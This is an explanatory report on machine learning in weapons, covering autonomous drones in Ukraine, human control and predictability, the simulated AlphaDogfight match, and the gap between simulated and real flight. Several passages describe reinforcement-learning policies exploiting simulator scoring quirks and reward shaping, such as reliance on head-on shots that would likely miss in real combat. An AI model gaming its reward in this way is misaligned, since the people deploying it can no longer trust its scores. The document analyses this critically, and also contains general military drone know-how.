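# Machine learning at near-human level in military systems, and how it affects predictability and control

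## What machine learning has changed in weapons, and what has to be judged

Machine learning is a way of making software by training it on examples or practice instead of writing out each rule by hand. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from such training. Armed forces use machine learning to recognise targets in video, steer drones and aircraft, and help draft plans. On some military tasks, learned systems now reach human-level performance, meaning they match skilled people on a stated task, under stated conditions and by a stated measure. Those qualifications matter to anyone who has to test, approve, command or report on such a weapon, because a good score on the stated task does not show what the weapon will do elsewhere, how often it will fail there, or whether anyone could stop it.

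Weapons could pick their own targets before they used machine learning. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the late 1980s, circles until its receiver picks up a radar signal and then dives on the source. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, fires at incoming missiles by itself. Both are autonomous weapon systems, meaning that once activated, they can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Programmers wrote the rules that trigger them, in the form "if the sensor reading meets these conditions, attack". *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) treats the Harpy as predictable because its tracking function is so simple. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, adds that engineers can trace why this kind of code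 turned a given input into a given output, even after accidents, some of which have been tragic.

The rules could be short because the targets were easy to describe. A radar can be detected by its transmissions, and a missile is a fast object in a mostly empty sky. Commanders also used these weapons in simple surroundings. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says that armed forces have generally used them where civilians are absent, and often under human supervision. It warns that these limits are now loosening.

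### How a network learns

Suppose a company wants a home camera to send an alert whenever the cat is on the kitchen table. A programmer could write rules based on pointed ears, four legs and a tail, but they would fail when the cat curled up with its back to the camera. So engineers collect thousands of pictures, and people label each one "cat" or "no cat". These labelled pictures are the training data. A neural network takes a picture's pixel values, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic units, and produces a score for each label. Each connection between units has a strength, a number that sets how much one unit's output counts in the next unit's sum. The strengths start out random, so the scores are useless at first. The training program compares each score with the label, adjusts the strengths slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over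 the whole collection many times.

The network is a function f(x, w), where x is the picture and w is the list of connection strengths. Training adjusts w to make the average error over the training pictures small. When the network is used, w stays fixed and only x changes.

Training a neural network takes far more computing power than running it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. About 5,000 specialised chips generated its practice games and 64 more trained the network, but the trained program needed only four to play. A small computer on a cheap drone can therefore run a network that only a large installation could have trained.

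Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who used to make cameras for pet owners, now runs The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm whose drones carry a neural network trained on hours of combat footage. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight in which a pilot steered the drone by hand and selected an old car that an employee was driving down a dirt road. When the software signalled that it had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. In combat, the software takes over for about the last 500 metres.

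Nobody can look up the network's rule for recognizing a cat, because training stored it in a very long list of numbers, none of which means "ear". ARI contrasts this with the "deterministic" code of older weapons, although a network with fixed connection strengths is also deterministic in that it returns the same score for the same picture, and an engineer can repeat the whole calculation. The problem is with untested pictures, because training only reduced the average error on pictures like those in the collection. It gives no guarantee about a fox, which the network will still score, possibly high for "cat". A legal reviewer therefore cannot clear a learned weapon by reading its code and has to rely on tests, which are only reliable to the extent that they resemble the battlefield.

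Engineers could also let a weapon keep learning after delivery, so that w changed in the field and the weapon in use was no longer the one testers had examined. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think such a weapon almost certainly could not go through the testing that armed forces must do before fielding it.

### Why written rules fell short, and what changed

Images of a tank from above at noon, the same tank under a net at dusk and a burnt-out wreck have few pixel values in common, and no programmer has managed to write rules that distinguish the working tank from the wreck in all weathers. Agile flight is hard to program because a pilot in a turning fight continuously adjusts the controls against an opponent who is doing the same, and each move is good or bad only because of what follows it. Skilled pilots can do this but cannot describe it as a list of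 conditions. Reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error and rewards good outcomes, needs no such list. Planning starts from an order in ordinary language and reports that may be late or false, and it involves more combinations of units, routes and timings than any rule book could cover. Language models, which are large networks trained on text and often images, can at least accept the order as written.

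Neural networks are many decades old. UNIDIR credits their later success to large data sets, more computing power and better algorithms. ImageNet, a public collection for training image recognition, held over 14 million labelled pictures by 2018. The war in Ukraine has also produced training data. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the conflict.

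Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, gives a figure for Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, that is close to the half a million hours of Ukrainian footage. The study argues that armed forces have nothing comparable for unfamiliar and complex environments. The Ukrainian footage narrows that gap in the amount of data, but hardly in its relevance to such environments. Waymo's hours come from the places where its cars will drive, whereas the footage provides a great deal of evidence about Ukraine and much weaker evidence about a jungle or a crowded strait.

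Where real data are scarce, engineers can sometimes simulate them. AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself, without using any human games, and beat the previous version 100 games to 0. According to UNIDIR, this approach works when the goal is clear, the environment is sufficiently constrained, and a computer can simulate the interactions. Go meets all three conditions and an air duel comes fairly close, but combat in a town full of civilians does not.

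Much of this technology began outside weapons laboratories. Researchers publish trained networks for anyone to download, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that many military systems rest on civilian models and tools. The Pentagon's targeting platform, Maven, now includes Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Reusing existing models saves years of work, but the firm selling a weapon may not know what data they were trained on.

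### Why armed forces want autonomy

Jamming is the most pressing reason to make drones autonomous. A jammer can cut the radio link between pilot and drone or drown out satellite navigation, and UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* names this as one of the main reasons for autonomy in Ukraine. The usual answer is terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, often after the link has gone. Like NPR, Valle (2026), in the Norwegian report *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, describes pilots still flying by hand and neural networks finishing the approach. Another answer needs no machine learning. Steckler reports that a growing number of drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control without radio. Because a cable can replace the radio link, jamming is only sometimes a reason to remove the pilot. ARI raises the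 more serious problem that a pilot who cannot reach a drone cannot call it back.

Skilled operators are also scarce. In *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026), Azhnyuk says Ukraine will build over seven million small piloted drones this year. Steckler thinks most such drones are only as effective as the person flying them. Radio Tavisupleba's *როგორ შეცვალა გაციფრულებამ და ხელოვნურმა ინტელექტმა ომი უკრაინაში*, a Georgian account of digital technology in the war, reports that Ukraine also has a worse shortage of soldiers than Russia. Software that handles the final approach should let less practised pilots succeed, although each flight still needs a pilot.

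The case for speed rests on how many targets staff can process in a day. An American intelligence official cited by Steckler put this at fewer than 100 before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Maven included Claude. In the first 38 days of the war in Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or roughly 340 a day. If both sets of figures are right, target processing no longer limits the pace of strikes. Steckler doubts that the pace achieved much, because the bombardment has produced few favourable results. Azhnyuk, who sells the technology, told NPR that an enemy's machines could decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours or days. His argument applies much better to missile defence than to an attack on a parked lorry.

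Guidance that was once limited to expensive missiles is now cheap enough to put on expendable drones. The company The Fourth Law sells it for $300 per drone, and such guidance has reportedly produced large gains in hit rates. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, while the Switchblade, an American equivalent, costs roughly $100,000.

### Where use stands in 2026

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, interviewed Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers and people in industry, and found in August 2026 that most American military AI consists of narrow tools that help people sort data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Drones have become more autonomous but still need a good deal of piloting. Every uncrewed system has at least one human pilot, and many have a whole crew. Even swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, fly under a pilot's control.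 The head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026, and his view carries some weight because he would profit from excitement about it.

Part of the explanation is that small drones have limited carrying capacity and power. The best object-detection networks that fit on board perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Systems that combine images with reasoning in language might be able to tell a wreck from a working vehicle or a combatant from a civilian, but they are still largely limited to simulations and demonstrations.

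This describes most of what is in use, but some weapons are more autonomous. A weapon can need a pilot for most of its flight and still make the final target selection without one. An expert who spoke to UNN described a drone that its operator guides to the right area and that then searches for and identifies the target by itself, even if it loses the link. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's Lancet, which is widely used in Ukraine, as reportedly capable of autonomous targeting.

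Steckler also plays down the novelty, since American weapons had automatic target recognition and terminal guidance decades ago. He sees scale and cost as the biggest change, while ARI calls the present a categorically new phase. ARI's view is the better one for judging a weapon, because two weapons with the same function can call for quite different evidence. A reviewer can read the conditions that set off a Harpy, but nobody can read them in a network trained on combat footage.

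### Autonomy, human control and predictability

The definition of an autonomous weapon system given above follows the US Department of Defense and does not mention learning. Lundgren and Wood object that it is broad enough to include landmines, but it does show that autonomy and learning are separate properties. The Harpy is autonomous but uses no machine learning. The Fourth Law's drone depends on machine learning, but a person chose the target in the flight that NPR watched.

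States adopted a similar characterization by consensus in Geneva on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair of those talks records two understandings that help with borderline cases, in another United Nations transcript. The first is that a system's capabilities count, whatever its designers intended. The second distinguishes between people choosing a particular formation to attack and people naming only a class of target and leaving the system to determine which objects to hit. Under the second, a drone sent to attack any tank in a valley is an autonomous weapon, while one that can only pursue the tank its pilot picked is not. A drone that can do both would seem to count as an autonomous weapon, however its crew uses it.

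People often classify weapons by the human's role in an attack. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after activation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that one weapon may move between these modes within a mission. With terminal guidance, for example, the pilot is in the loop when choosing the target but may be out of it seconds later if the link fails. The labels work better for single functions (finding, choosing, steering, striking) than for whole weapons.

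Human control is the ability of people to decide on the use of force, limit it, and stop it in time. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the same Geneva group, lists practical measures for this, including limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks, a ban on the system significantly changing its own mission without human involvement, and a way to deactivate it in time. People set several of these measures before launch, so they keep some control if the radio link is lost, but they can no longer change their decision.

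Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do, and how often it will fail, in a given setting. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, considers it alongside understandability, which is whether the system acts for intelligible reasons. A weapon can have either without the other. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that the Geneva draft makes predictability and reliability separate requirements.

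An imaginary recogniser flags 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. On a front with 100 tanks and 10 civilian cars, it flags about 95 tanks and very probably no cars. On a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian cars, it flags nine or ten tanks and about ten cars, so roughly half of what it marks for attack is civilian. The recogniser has the same error rates in both places, but a weapon that relies on it is far more dangerous to civilians on the road. The example also holds those rates constant, whereas smoke, decoys and an opponent who studies the system will all shift them.

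A performance figure for a component means little without knowing where, when and against what the weapon will operate. The software in a Harpy loitering munition does exactly what its programmers wrote, but its operators may not know what is next to the radar it finds. Conversely, a weapon that uses an opaque neural network may give quite predictable results if it is confined to a stretch of sea that holds only warships.

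Anyone judging a learned weapon needs answers to these questions:

1. What did the system learn, from what data or practice, and was the comparison with human performance a fair one?
2. If it learned in simulation, how much of the skill survives in a real aircraft?
3. How well does it recognise targets, and on whose pictures did anyone measure that?
4. If a language model drafts plans or directs other machines, who or what checks its output?
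5. How does performance change when the place, the weather or the enemy's behaviour differs from the training?
6. How many trials stand behind the stated failure rate, and are they enough to support it?
7. What separate limits still hold when the learned software goes wrong?
8. Will a person have the time, the information and the means to step in?
9. Given all that, should the system go into service, go in under restrictions, or stay out?

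## Testing a machine against a human: simulated dogfights

In August 2020, a learned system beat an experienced American F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft. Heron Systems, an American firm of about 30 people, had trained it for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest set up by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to test whether software could learn this kind of flying. The program won mostly by flying straight at its opponent and shooting. It learned this attack in training, without anyone at Heron programming it, so interpreting the score requires examining how the program learned.

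### Learning from rewards

Heron trained its program by reinforcement learning, which works by trial, error and reward. Lockheed Martin's program came second in the contest. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), written by its developers, describes each part of the training process.

The *state* is the information the program receives at a given moment. In the contest this included the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft and the damage each had taken. The *action* is what the program does next, in this case with the throttle and the control surfaces. The simulator then calculates where both aircraft go and returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that is higher when things have gone well. The *policy* is the network that takes in a state and gives a probability for each possible action, so the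 program can still try actions that have not worked well so far. An untrained policy flies at random and crashes. Training adjusts the network's connection strengths so that actions with good consequences become more likely.

A good turn may bring a reward only several seconds later, so training does not look at each reward separately. It maximises the average, over many fights, of a discounted sum:

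r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The lower γ is, the more it favours quick gains over preparation for later ones.

For example, two aircraft might meet nose to nose. The program flying one of them can hold its course and shoot, which immediately deals 6 points of damage, but it also takes 4. Or it can turn away and work round behind the opponent. This gains nothing at first, but four steps later the program deals 5 points of damage and takes none.

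| What the reward counts | γ | Value of the head-on shot | Value of getting behind | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage dealt | 0.9 | 6 | 5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.3 | Head-on shot |
| Damage dealt minus damage taken | 0.9 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3.3 | Getting behind |
| Damage dealt minus damage taken | 0.7 | 2 | 5 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 1.2 | Head-on shot |

The aircraft and the opponent are the same in every row. Reviewers should ask to see the reward function used to train a policy, because they can read it even if they cannot interpret the policy itself.

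Lockheed Martin used this effect deliberately by training three policies on different rewards. One received the most reward for staying behind the opponent, where the opponent cannot shake it off. The rewards for the other two did not depend on the direction of attack, and both learned to attack from anywhere, including head-on. Of these two, one received more reward for hits at close range and took riskier shots, while the other received the same reward at any range and flew more cautiously. A fourth policy switched among the three during a fight.

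The developers had to add such rewards because the simulator rewarded only damage. An untrained program flies at random and almost never points its nose at a nearby opponent, so it would learn nothing from damage alone. Adding these extra rewards is known as reward shaping. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that shaping often encourages unintended behaviour, and that it limits what a program can discover because the developer has already prescribed part of the solution. Their team ran the contest for DARPA at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and trained practice opponents for it. To train them, the team preferred to start with an easy version of the task and make it harder in stages.

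Practice also needs varied opponents, because a program that meets only one will learn to beat that one. In self-play, a program fights copies of itself. APL kept a pool of frozen earlier versions and matched the newest version against them, mostly the stronger ones. When the newest version won often enough, a copy joined the pool. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the match, describes a larger league at Heron, with 102 programs that had different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, credits the league with making the winner robust against any opponent. But its members were all programs in one simulator, and it could prepare the winner only for tactics that some member had come up with.

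Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, explains the head-on attack in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). The reward depended mainly on the angle between the aircraft's nose and the target, and on the distance between them. As the league got better at classic manoeuvres, more fights ended in draws, and he thinks the programs that then managed to win were those that opened with a head-on shot. Lockheed Martin's experience fits this account, because a reward for pointing at the target is as high from the front as from behind.

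### The contest

Eight teams, ranging from a four-person firm to Lockheed Martin, started work in September 2019. Darcey told Host, in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, that Heron's program learned everything from handling the aircraft to tactics, while some rivals used rules from experts or combined rules with learning. At the first trial, in November, the programs could barely fly. By January their moves looked to pilots like basic fighter manoeuvres.

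The final event took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, puts Heron's record against other programs at 213 kills and 16 losses. Heron's program then flew against a pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and was a graduate of the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. He lost all five fights without firing a shot.

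Accounts of Heron's training differ on what the figure of four billion refers to. *AI Versus Ace*, a short news item, reports four billion dogfights, equivalent to roughly 12 years of combat experience. Aviation Week mentions both "billions of dogfights" and at least four billion training examples. Four billion fights in 12 years would last about a tenth of a second each, so the figure cannot refer to dogfights. Darcey told Overt Defense that it refers to blocks of simulated time, which he thinks were 100 milliseconds long. This fits Bell's statement that the program adjusted the controls about ten times a second. Four billion blocks of that length make 400 million seconds, or 12.7 years. A contest fight could last at most five minutes, so there was time for at least 1.3 million fights, and the true number was probably in the millions. Darcey also gave a figure of 31 years of flight time,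 which would take almost ten billion blocks, so perhaps the four billion covers only part of the training.

### A checklist for comparisons with humans

Some developers already have to think about how to report comparisons with people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks how many people took part, what qualified them, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. A contest between a machine and a pilot raises further questions:

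1. Did both sides have the same information, in a form they could use?
2. Did they have the same controls and face the same physical strain?
3. Did the same rules bind both, and did the scoring resemble the effect of a real weapon?
4. Did both have the same to lose?
5. How long could each side study the other, and could it adapt?
6. How many people took part, how good were they, and how many bouts did each fight?
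7. Is the task in the test the one the system will perform in service?

The program received the exact position and motion of both aircraft, with no sensor errors. APL worked with pilots on a headset display meant to give Banger the same information, including an enlarged outline of the enemy aircraft, its distance and the closing speed. But he had to read the display while flying, whereas the program took in every number at every step. Darcey concedes that this gave the program a great advantage. No aircraft gets such exact data in combat, and errors would probably do the most damage to the skill that won the match, holding a narrow aim on a fast target.

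Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the eight programs, points out that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality. But the simulator also spared him the forces of a real fight. The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* notes that the last bout involved prolonged turning at nine times the force of gravity. Its author once went home and took a nap after enduring that for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge.

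The program had to respect the F-16's limits, so it could not turn more tightly than the real aircraft. Reaction speed mattered less than some reports suggest. Heron's program made about ten adjustments a second, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes adjustments at "nanosecond level". Lockheed Martin's program made 50 adjustments a second and lost. Bell attributes Heron's better aim to smoother control.

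In training, American pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take head-on gunshots. The simulator enforced neither rule for either aircraft, and Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, says both aircraft broke the limits routinely. But Banger had built his habits under the training rules, and he said the program exploited that. The rules do not apply in war, so the match partly exposed a weakness in how pilots train. However, keeping a distance also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

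The scoring is harder to defend because it made head-on gun attacks dependable. The simulator did not model bullets. Instead, an aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a narrow cone in front of its opponent's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, and the damage mounted faster at closer range. With a real gun, the Navy commander writes, a head-on pass leaves about three seconds to work out range, lead and direction, and even then a hit is unlikely. Training on the simulator's scoring therefore rewarded a program for taking shots that would probably miss in real combat.

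Nobody could die in the simulator, but only the human pilot had spent years flying aircraft in which a collision can kill. In earlier rounds, Heron's program sometimes came within 100 feet of its opponent. Testers could reduce the effect of this difference by counting every near miss as a loss for the aircraft that caused it.

The pilot had an advantage in studying his opponent, because he had watched the earlier heats and could change tactics between bouts, while the contest rules barred the programs from learning during the event. But the whole match took about ten minutes, which left him little time to adapt. In the fifth bout he took the fight down towards the minimum altitude and lasted longer, but still lost. Earlier versions of Heron's program had dropped below that limit in almost half of their defensive situations, a fault the company had since trained away.

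The program's 12.7 years of practice amount to about 111,000 hours, more than 50 times what Banger had flown in the F-16. This difference hardly matters when judging a finished weapon, since the finished policy is what will fly. But the program cannot get that much practice at tasks that no simulator can reproduce, so the difference matters there.

### How much five wins prove

If the two sides had been evenly matched and the bouts independent, the program would have had a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of winning all five, so luck is a poor explanation. If the program's chance of winning each bout is p, its chance of winning five in a row is p⁵, which is below 5 per cent when p is less than about 0.55. Five independent wins therefore show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the program wins more than about 55 per cent of bouts. This is a much weaker claim than "5–0" suggests, because a program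 that won 55 bouts in 100 would be only slightly better than its opponent.

Even this claim holds only if the bouts were independent, and they were not. The same pilot fought the same unchanged program five times, so an attack he could not counter in the first bout was likely to work again. Suppose half of all F-16 pilots could counter the head-on attack and always beat the program, while the other half could not and always lost. The program would win half of its bouts overall, as an evenly matched opponent would, but a five-bout match against one randomly chosen pilot would end 5–0 for the program half the time instead of once in 32. The match is strong evidence of the program's advantage over Banger, because the Navy commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by the program and none by the pilot, but as evidence about F-16 pilots in general it is close to a sample of one.

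The programs may have fought more than one human pilot. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. A second sweep by a different program makes a fluke less likely, but Pope and colleagues do not name the graduate, who may have been Banger again. Defense Daily's *Heron Systems Wins Crown in DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* mentions Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps pilots, whereas DeMay and colleagues describe a single match against a human in the final. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try to beat the programs. A test of 50 bouts would have been far more informative with a different pilot in each bout than with the same pilot throughout.

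All five bouts also began from neutral positions, with neither aircraft at an advantage. Lockheed Martin's developers found that their individual policies performed differently depending on the starting position and the opponent, so the bouts provide little evidence about fights that begin with an enemy behind.

The team also found that the same network, given the same input, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on two types of graphics processor. With 50 control decisions a second, these differences built up until a fight that the program won on one machine could end in a loss on the other. The team reduced the problem by cutting off the last decimal places. Testers should therefore run a learned system on the hardware it will use in service.

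Some published results involve no people. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) reports an 80 per cent win rate for programs trained for air combat between teams of ten. Their opponents were also programs, which chose between attacking, manoeuvring for position and fleeing with fixed probabilities. The researchers plan to collect feedback from real pilots. Until the programs are compared with human pilots, the win rate is no evidence of human-level performance.

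### Building trust, or "AI theater"

In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek says the goal was to earn the respect of fighter pilots by showing that a program could quickly learn basic manoeuvres and use them in a simulated fight. The organisers did not present the match as proof that software could replace pilots. DARPA wanted pilots to hand over the flying so that they could direct several aircraft at once, but pilots will not hand it over to software they distrust. Javorsek counted convincing even a couple of pilots as a success. Banger was convinced on one point, saying it would be dishonest to claim that he distrusted the program's fine control and its ability to score kills.

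Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who then directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, called the match "totally AI theater" in FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. She suspected that DARPA had picked dogfighting because it is cool and relatively easy to program. She added, in a post that appears in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), that humans had no chance because dogfights follow strict rules and the winner is whoever can fly longest at the aircraft's limits. She would take notice when software could reliably tell combatants from non-combatants. Ian McCulloh, chief data scientist at the consultancy Accenture Federal Services, thought it was too simple to call the match theater, because the result would prompt useful research.

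The two camps agree about much of what happened. Javorsek himself said that simulation is "doomed to succeed", and that the programs might have exploited a quirk of the simulator. Heron's long record against other programs cannot rule that out, since all of them flew in the same simulator. The camps disagree about whether a demonstration like this is a good reason for trust. It justifies the narrow trust that Banger expressed, but it did not support David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, who said as he opened the event that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Javorsek estimated that even a perfect system would need about ten years to get into a combat jet such as the F-15 or F-16.

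Cummings's objection is also stronger on the last item of the checklist. The Navy commander defends dogfighting as a test because he has never met a pilot who is above average at it but struggles with other missions. That inference is sensible for people, because a pilot who dogfights well has also learned to judge a situation, work with others and follow orders, and the score reflects some of this. Heron's program had learned only one task. Darcey says it could not accept any input from a human, and that it would have trouble in a two-against-two fight if its wingman did not attack head-on as it did. A score that is good evidence of wider ability in a pilot may therefore be no evidence of it in a program.

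Heron's next step was to try its software on small drones with a wingspan of two or three feet, which Darcey expected to crash. Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets* recounts that DARPA's follow-on programme put AI in control of a modified F-16, the X-62A, in December 2022.

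## From simulation to real aircraft

The simulation-to-reality gap is the performance a learned system loses when it moves from a simulator to the real world. Heron's 5–0 win could not measure that loss because the whole contest took place in a simulator that supplied exact data. Learned policies have since flown real drones and jets, and the best-documented case is civilian. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone from Delft University of Technology that beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, and reports the drone's crashes as well as its wins. Armed forces and their suppliers have published much less about their own aircraft.

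### Where the gap comes from

A simulator works out an aircraft's next state from its present state, the command it receives and a list of physical values:

next state = f(state, command, θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for values such as mass, drag and motor strength. If θ is wrong, or if f leaves out an effect such as the way fast-moving air changes a propeller's thrust, the policy is trained on a simulated aircraft that behaves differently from the real one. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because the policy can earn reward by exploiting a mistake in the physics as easily as by flying well. The AlphaDogfight simulator's scoring of head-on shots had a similar effect.

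Real sensors also have errors. A drone can estimate its position by measuring its acceleration and adding it up over time, but this adds up the errors too. If the accelerometer is off by a constant amount b, the estimated position is off by ½bt² after t seconds. An accelerometer error of 0.1 metres per second squared, about 1 per cent of gravity, puts the estimated position off by 5 metres after ten seconds, which is more than three times the width of the 1.5-metre gate openings in Abu Dhabi.

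Delay is another cause, because the drone keeps moving while its software processes an image. The Delft team simulated an image delay of 17 milliseconds. At its top speed of 28 metres a second, the drone flies almost half a metre in that time. In the simulation, treating old images as current gave a typical position error of 29 centimetres, and allowing for the delay cut the error to 10 centimetres.

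A simple mismatch in data rates can also cause problems when a policy moves from simulation to a real aircraft. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a policy trained on data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second. In early flight tests, the aircraft supplied data only 10 to 20 times a second, and the paper lists matching the two rates among its key lessons. In later tests, three of six runs against a real target aircraft succeeded, with pilots taking over to avoid a collision. A tester can check for this mismatch by comparing the two rates, without understanding the network.

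### Narrowing the gap

Engineers can start by measuring the real vehicle and putting the results into the simulator. To find out how the drone's mass was distributed, the Delft team removed its propellers, threw it spinning into the air and read its gyroscope as it fell. But measurements go out of date as batteries drain and parts wear, and two drones of the same model are never quite identical.

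Developers therefore also use domain randomisation, which varies θ at random during training so that each practice flight uses a slightly different aircraft. Training then maximises the average score over the range of aircraft, and the policy has to work on all of them.

The width of that range affects what the policy learns. Suppose a drone can fly a tight line around a track in 16 seconds or a wide line in 20, but crashes on the tight line if its motors are weak. Training counts a crash as 30 extra seconds. If every simulated drone has strong motors, training favours the tight line. If one in three has weak motors, the tight line averages 16 + 30/3 = 26 seconds, so training favours the wide one. If only one in ten has weak motors, the average falls to 19 seconds and training favours the tight line again. A reviewer can ask for these ranges, as for the reward function, and judge whether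 they cover the aircraft and weather that the system will meet.

The Delft team trained several policies for the race and found a similar trade-off between speed and reliability. The fastest policy, for which the team narrowed the range of some randomised values, completed the course in about 16 seconds. The most reliable took about 23 seconds and completed 38 of its 43 flights. The policies also had different rewards, so the ranges explain only part of the difference. On the fastest lap, the forces on the drone differed substantially from the simulator's standard values, at times by more than 30 per cent, but the drone stayed stable. This is good evidence that randomisation can make up for imperfect physics in the simulator.

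However, it only protects against errors that the developers thought to vary. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but that simulated crash rates were less accurate. Their simulator did not accurately reproduce the camera software's mistakes in estimating position, which caused some of the real crashes. In simulation every policy succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, but the one that won the main event completed only five of its seven real flights. Seven flights are too few to give a precise rate, but the simulator's poor prediction of failures still matters, because anyone assessing a weapon cares more about failures than lap times.

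Developers can use records of real flights to help correct such errors, either by improving the simulator and retraining the policy or by adjusting the software around the policy. After collecting data at higher speeds, the Delft team added more aerodynamic effects to its simulator. It also had to keep correcting for the camera, which sat on a flexible mount and shifted slightly with every crash or repair. An error of 2 degrees in the camera's angle misplaces a gate 10 metres away by about 35 centimetres. After a crash, the team flew the course with one of its safer policies. A program then searched for the camera angles at which the predicted outlines of the gates best overlapped the outlines in the recorded images. In tests, this recovered the angles to within about a degree.

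Swift, an earlier drone that in 2022 became the first to beat champion-level pilots, learned its corrections with a motion-capture system. Such a system tracks the drone from outside with fixed equipment that few places have. The Delft method uses only the drone's own recordings, but it requires objects of known size and position. Flight data also cover only conditions in which someone has already flown, and testers have to examine a policy again after it is retrained.

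### The race in Abu Dhabi

The organisers gave every team the same kind of drone, with one forward-facing camera and basic motion sensors, and banned external positioning systems. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that expert human pilots also race with a single camera view. Azhari and Han's team, from the Korean university KAIST, came third in the main event. In terms of the information available to each side, the comparison with humans was therefore much fairer than the AlphaDogfight match, although the Delft drone also had a map of the gates and could measure its own acceleration.

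The Delft drone used two neural networks. One marked which pixels in each image belonged to a gate. The team trained it on 500 real photographs and 3,500 artificial ones, made by pasting gates onto pictures of places such as warehouses and car parks. They also varied the lighting and added blur and noise, which is domain randomisation for images. Hand-written software then found the corners of each gate and calculated the drone's position from the gate's known size and position. A Kalman filter, a standard method of combining uncertain measurements, merged this result with the motion sensors' readings.

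The other network took the resulting estimate of position and motion and sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. It had learned by reinforcement learning entirely in simulation and flew the real drone without further training. Most autonomous drones have a conventional controller between the planning software and the motors. Leaving this controller out shortened the delay and let the drone fly closer to its physical limits.

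The Delft drone won the main event, a solo time trial over two laps of 11 gates. Its top speed across the competition was about 100 kilometres an hour. KAIST's drone used a learned gate detector, but it followed a path computed in advance with a conventional controller, and its top speed in the time trial was 43.2 kilometres an hour. This suggests that learned control gave Delft an advantage, but the teams differed in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

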